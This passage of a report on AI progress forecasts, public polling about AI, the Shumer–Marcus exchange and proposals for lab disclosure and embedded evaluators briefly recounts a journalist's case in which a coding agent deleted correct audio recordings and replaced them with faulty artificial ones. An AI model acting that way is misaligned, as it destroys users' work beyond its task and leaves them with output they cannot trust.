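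Several simple extrapolations support the first forecast. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for how much work Claude leads gives late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own speedup gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate. Only a small share of the runs matched, and the group could not establish why the rest were wrong. When the group also required the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

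Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist whose check of public data had largely supported METR, has also become more doubtful. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report does not address whether automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines mostly doubt that second step, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. His point does not affect the first forecast but weakens the second, which requires both steps within about a year.

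He also thinks METR may have credited AI with gains that came from more computing power for experiments. METR didn't rule this out, and a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice the trend level of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. If that happened at Anthropic, the speedup due to AI would be well below 1.7, and forecasts that start from 1.7 would give dates that are too early.

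Anthropic's forecast can be checked much sooner, because the company has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. Mother Jones reports that even people who fear extreme risks from AI usually think those risks are still a few years away.

### Benchmarks and practical effects

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. The 2025 survey supports his first claim better than his second. Its respondents were among the people most bullish about AI, yet their revenue forecast was barely half the true figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2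 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Forecasts were too low for AI sales, by a wide margin, as well as for benchmarks. But revenue measures what people will pay for, and progress has lagged on measures closer to finished work. In METR's first trial, outside experts expected AI to save programmers a lot of time, but it slowed them down. Naam estimates that AI 2027 overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Part of that gap, though probably not most of it, arises because the two measures count different people's working time.

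Forecasts for a single kind of work can differ almost as much, depending on the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it predicts task lengths closer to hours or days. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate what models sometimes manage and still overestimate what people can hand over without checking.

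The labs' new records would allow better tests of practical forecasts. Forecasters who disagree about 2027 could each predict what share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks OpenAI's agents will finish on their own next spring. For this test to work, OpenAI would have to keep its method fixed and publish the results for each type of work.

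## What the public has heard, used and been shown

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and about half say it is moving faster than they expected. They seem to know much less about agents, which are central to the labs' claims about acceleration. Until November 2026, even an attentive reader had no good way to learn how much research had sped up inside the labs.

### What people might fail to understand

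People who say the public doesn't understand AI progress may mean that it doesn't know what today's models can do, how quickly they are improving, or what the consequences will be. A programmer who works with an agent every day knows what it does well and badly, but can't easily tell whether progress has sped up since last year. Someone who has read about METR's estimate knows more about the pace but may never have seen an agent at work. Either could be wrong about what AI will do to jobs.

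Polls measure opinions better than they measure any of this knowledge. People can say how worried they are about AI without knowing much about it, and many questions about AI's abilities have no agreed answer, so responses can't be marked right or wrong.

### What people have heard and used

*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February. About half used AI chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. The most common use was searching for information. Forty-four percent of adults used ChatGPT, and 6% used Claude.

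Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows that the share of people who said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, then barely moved, reaching 48% in February 2026. Pew had removed a sentence explaining AI from the question, so the last two figures aren't perfectly comparable.

Pew also asked people what type of AI came to mind first. Chatbots came to mind for 29%, robots or science fiction for 8%, and agents for fewer than 0.5%. This suggests that most people picture AI as something that answers questions, not something that works for hours on its own. They may still have heard of agents, since someone who uses one every day might think of ChatGPT first.

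Many people may not see the newer tools for some time. Two-thirds of those who didn't use chatbots, or about a third of all adults, thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

Other surveys find much higher use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before a survey in mid-May. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts personal use of AI at 68%. Pew's figure covers anyone who ever uses a chatbot, including those who used one last week, so it should have been the higher one if the surveys were comparable. Use grew between February and May, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Differences in wording and in who answers each survey are more likely reasons. The trends are more reliable than the levels, and all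 three surveys found large increases since 2024 or early 2025.

Evidence on the use of agents is weaker. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults, in which 8% said they used "agentic AI", 18% thought agents were a good idea and 41% were unsure. The public relations firm that published the survey did not disclose how it had defined agents for respondents. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical* (2026) reports that 16% of people across 23 markets had recently used AI that acts without human intervention. This category includes self-driving vehicles, which 9% had used.

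These surveys are mostly about errands. In an October survey of 1,442 Australian adults, 26% said they would consider using a personal agent and 51% said they would not (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents*). Half wouldn't let one do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first. The task people were most willing to hand over was adding items to a shopping list. Someone who knows agents only as shopping assistants has little reason to connect them with faster AI research.

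Most of this evidence comes from rich countries, and awareness of AI varies widely between countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), more than half of adults in Japan and Germany have heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 4% in Bangladesh. In every country surveyed, people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot.

### How fast people think AI is moving

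In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked whether AI development was moving faster than people had expected. Pew and the polling company YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was moving too fast.

| Survey of US adults, 2026 | Too fast, or faster than expected | About right, or as expected | Too slow, or slower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
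| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 51% | 38% | 8% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% |

Opinion about the pace seems to have been fairly stable from February to July, even as the labs reported that AI was doing more and more of their work. Concern looks lower in July than in May because the May answers add up to 100%, while the July answers leave out 11% of people, who presumably weren't sure. Without those people, the July figures become 71%, 27% and 2%, exactly the same as in May. Pew's figures, treated the same way, are 75%, 23% and 2%.

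None of these questions is about whether AI is improving faster than it used to. "Too fast" is a judgement about what society can cope with. Someone could believe progress is slowing and still think it is too fast for schools or employers to adapt. "Faster than expected" compares progress with a person's earlier expectations, so steady progress would be faster than expected for anyone who had expected a slower pace.

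Quinnipiac's question is still the more informative of the two. People surprised by AI's speed outnumbered those surprised by its slowness by about six to one, which suggests that the public had tended to underestimate the pace. It doesn't show that the public still underestimates it, because people who notice they were wrong may change their expectations. Some may also misremember what they expected.

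The answers don't seem to depend much on how well people know the technology. Some 53% of people with a four-year college degree said AI was moving faster than they expected, compared with 50% of those without one. The share was 54% among both Generation Z and baby boomers, though 64% of Generation Z and only 29% of baby boomers thought they knew at least a good amount about AI. If the answers came mainly from personal experience with the tools, these groups should have differed more. Many people may instead be responding to how often they hear about AI.

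The Forecasting Research Institute asked the public and experts the same question about METR's 80% time horizon. The public expected somewhat slower progress, predicting that AI would reach eight-hour tasks seven years later than experts did. This is consistent with the polls on pace, since people can think AI is progressing uncomfortably fast and still expect less progress than experts do.

### Why impressions may lag

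Most people probably form their impressions of AI from chat products, but the largest recent gains have been in programming and other technical work. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* reports on a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 American workers in autumn 2025. About 12% used AI at work every day, compared with three in ten technology workers. The workers most likely to see what agents can do are therefore a minority.

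*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) found the most striking improvements in fields where a computer or an expert can easily verify an answer. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday would see little of that. Everyday questions may also saturate, as benchmarks do. If a model from 2024 already gave a good recipe for lentil soup, a model from 2026 can't give a much better one, and the person who asked has no reason to notice that the newer model could also repair a large program. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys don't test it.

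People may underestimate AI, as is commonly argued, because they use free versions, which are often weaker than paid ones. This is conjecture, since no survey discussed here compares the beliefs of free and paying users, and Pew did not ask whether people paid. But few people say they use Claude or agents, which suggests that few have tried the tools programmers find most impressive.

Some of the strongest models stay inside labs for months. When METR studied Anthropic, the three models that mattered most to its argument were not available to the public. This delay puts outsiders behind, but for most people it may matter less than how often they try new tools. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every four months, a lab's model that is three months ahead of the public can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. A person whose impressions are a year old is behind by a factor of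 eight, compared with 3.3 at the older doubling time of seven months. Faster progress therefore makes impressions go out of date sooner, even if people try new tools as often as before.

Both experts and members of the public who keep up with AI may misjudge its rate of change because they get used to it. Bengio and colleagues describe how reasoning models went from new to unremarkable everyday tools in less than a year, which they think makes it hard to judge how quickly capabilities are growing. Their explanation is an observation about the field, not the result of an experiment.

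### How the public could overestimate AI

Marketing and alarm can push impressions in the other direction. In YouGov's survey *Artificial Intelligence*, from August 2025 or earlier, people compared AI with professionals at several kinds of work.

| Type of work | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
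| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |

The 24% who thought AI was already better than professional scientists were almost certainly overestimating it. A year later, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still fell well short of a top conference's standard. The question was about research as a whole, though some people may have been thinking of a narrower skill, such as summarising articles.

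The answers about software are harder to judge right or wrong. In early 2025, AI slowed down experienced programmers who knew their code well, but helped people with simpler exercises. An even split between "better" and "worse" is reasonable given that evidence. So an average would hide the fact that some of the public overestimated AI, some probably underestimated it, and a fifth didn't know.

Companies that sell AI services benefit when adoption looks large. One survey reported that 40% of Americans would let agents act for them, counting everyone who chose at least one task from a list. According to Rijo, only 12% chose the most popular task, booking a restaurant. The firm behind the survey sells help with how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if businesses believe that agents will soon do the shopping.

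Expectations of job losses from AI have grown much faster than the evidence of them. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 70% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% eleven months earlier. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described AI's overall effect on employment as limited. But the poll asked about the future, so nobody can yet say the answers are wrong. Only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In a YouGov (2026) survey from late June, 56% of workers thought AI definitely or probably couldn't do other people's jobs as well as those people do, while 29% thought it could.

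Half of those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The poll measured how much people thought they knew, not how much they knew, and reading frightening articles could raise both confidence and concern. Still, the result counts against the idea that public alarm comes from ignorance and would fade if people learned more. Experts have overestimated AI too, as their predictions for METR's first trial showed.

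### A viral essay and its critic

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, published an essay telling a general audience that AI had reached a turning point. It had nearly 50 million views on X when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so many fewer people will have read the essay. It probably still reached many more people than any technical report on AI progress.

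Shumer wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job". He wrote about coding systems that could build whole applications from a description, and cited METR's chart as evidence that AI was finishing longer and longer tasks.

He was right that something had changed. Marcus concedes this and quotes a skilled programmer who had found, a couple of months earlier, that he could sometimes describe a program to a system and get back a correct one. The timing fits the jump in output that Demirer and colleagues found among Claude Code users after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

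Marcus was right about reliability. He pointed out that Shumer neither gave data showing that the systems could write complex applications without errors nor mentioned that METR's time horizons are based on a 50% success rate. He also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. While she was building an app, it deleted correctly pronounced recordings of English sounds and replaced them with artificial ones that were all slightly wrong. Eight months after the essay, OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them.

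Some of Marcus's other points are weaker. He faults Shumer for leaving out METR's first trial, in which programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. That is a good reason to doubt Shumer's account of his own productivity, but the trial tested tools from early 2025, not the ones Shumer described. Marcus also brings up an earlier model that Shumer had promoted with claims that others couldn't reproduce. This history justifies asking Shumer for better evidence, but not rejecting what other programmers had noticed too.

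The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. By early 2026 an agent could sometimes finish hours of a programmer's work in one attempt, but its user couldn't tell in advance when it would succeed. Marcus's friend thought this made the systems more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right. Shumer's essay alone would have led readers to expect too much of the tools, though anyone who took from the reply only that the essay was "hype" could have missed a real improvement.

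### What outsiders could know

Anyone who pays for access can test a released model, and groups such as Epoch AI publish their results. But information about how fast a lab's research is moving comes mostly from the lab itself. If METR's later judgement of Anthropic's August risk report is right, even a careful reader of that report, the best public source at the time, would have underestimated the acceleration.

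The November estimate gave outsiders a better source, but they still couldn't check the redacted evidence behind it. News coverage then had to leave out more detail. The American radio programme Marketplace reported both the doubling and AI's estimated share of it. Its short summary said that the finding covers only certain tasks and that AI's share is uncertain, but it omitted METR's range, which listeners needed to judge how rough the estimate is.

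News summaries like this matter because few people look for the information in other ways. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that only 10% of people worldwide use a chatbot for news each week. Very few people will read a technical report of a hundred pages or more. The surveys described above were all finished before METR published its estimate, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

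### Mandatory reports and outside evaluators

Several proposals would make labs disclose more, including the measures of automation that OpenAI and Chan and colleagues want them to report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which thezvi reviews. It would require:

- risk assessments that independent auditors check
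- testing and auditing of models
- evaluators who work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. His plan is about risk in general, but risk assessments can cover the pace of research, as Anthropic's already do, and evaluators inside a lab could check the figures.

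thezvi supports the plan but doubts that the requirements would have much force. A law can demand a report more easily than it can demand an honest one, and someone has to decide what the report must contain and whether it is good enough. Anthropic already has one safety framework written to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, alongside the policy it uses itself. A company that wanted to reveal little could write a report that met every formal requirement. Embedded evaluators could make this harder, because they would see the records as well as the report. However, thezvi reports that the labs have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

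The main objection to publishing more is that details could help rivals go faster, as McCandlish argued in defending the redactions to METR's report. This objection is much weaker against publishing the pace than against publishing methods. Rivals already know that Anthropic claims a large acceleration, and learning that the figure had moved from 1.9 to 2.2 would not tell them how to achieve it.

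A law could therefore require labs to publish their pace and how they calculated it, while evaluators inspected the rest in confidence. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, as it now has to trust METR. That would be easier if more than one group saw the evidence and the labs didn't choose them. Delaying the release of sensitive details would also reduce their value to rivals, though a warning about rapid acceleration could then come too late.

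The law would also have to set the method in advance. METR's ratio for Anthropic varied so much with the analysis that a company that chose its own baseline and benchmarks could get a figure low enough to avoid expensive safeguards. But benchmarks saturate, so a regulator would need the power to replace them without a new law, and to run the old and new tests together for a while so that the switch wasn't mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

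Comparable figures from every lab would also help pollsters. They could ask people whether the leading labs were improving their models faster than a year earlier, and then check the answers against the published figures.
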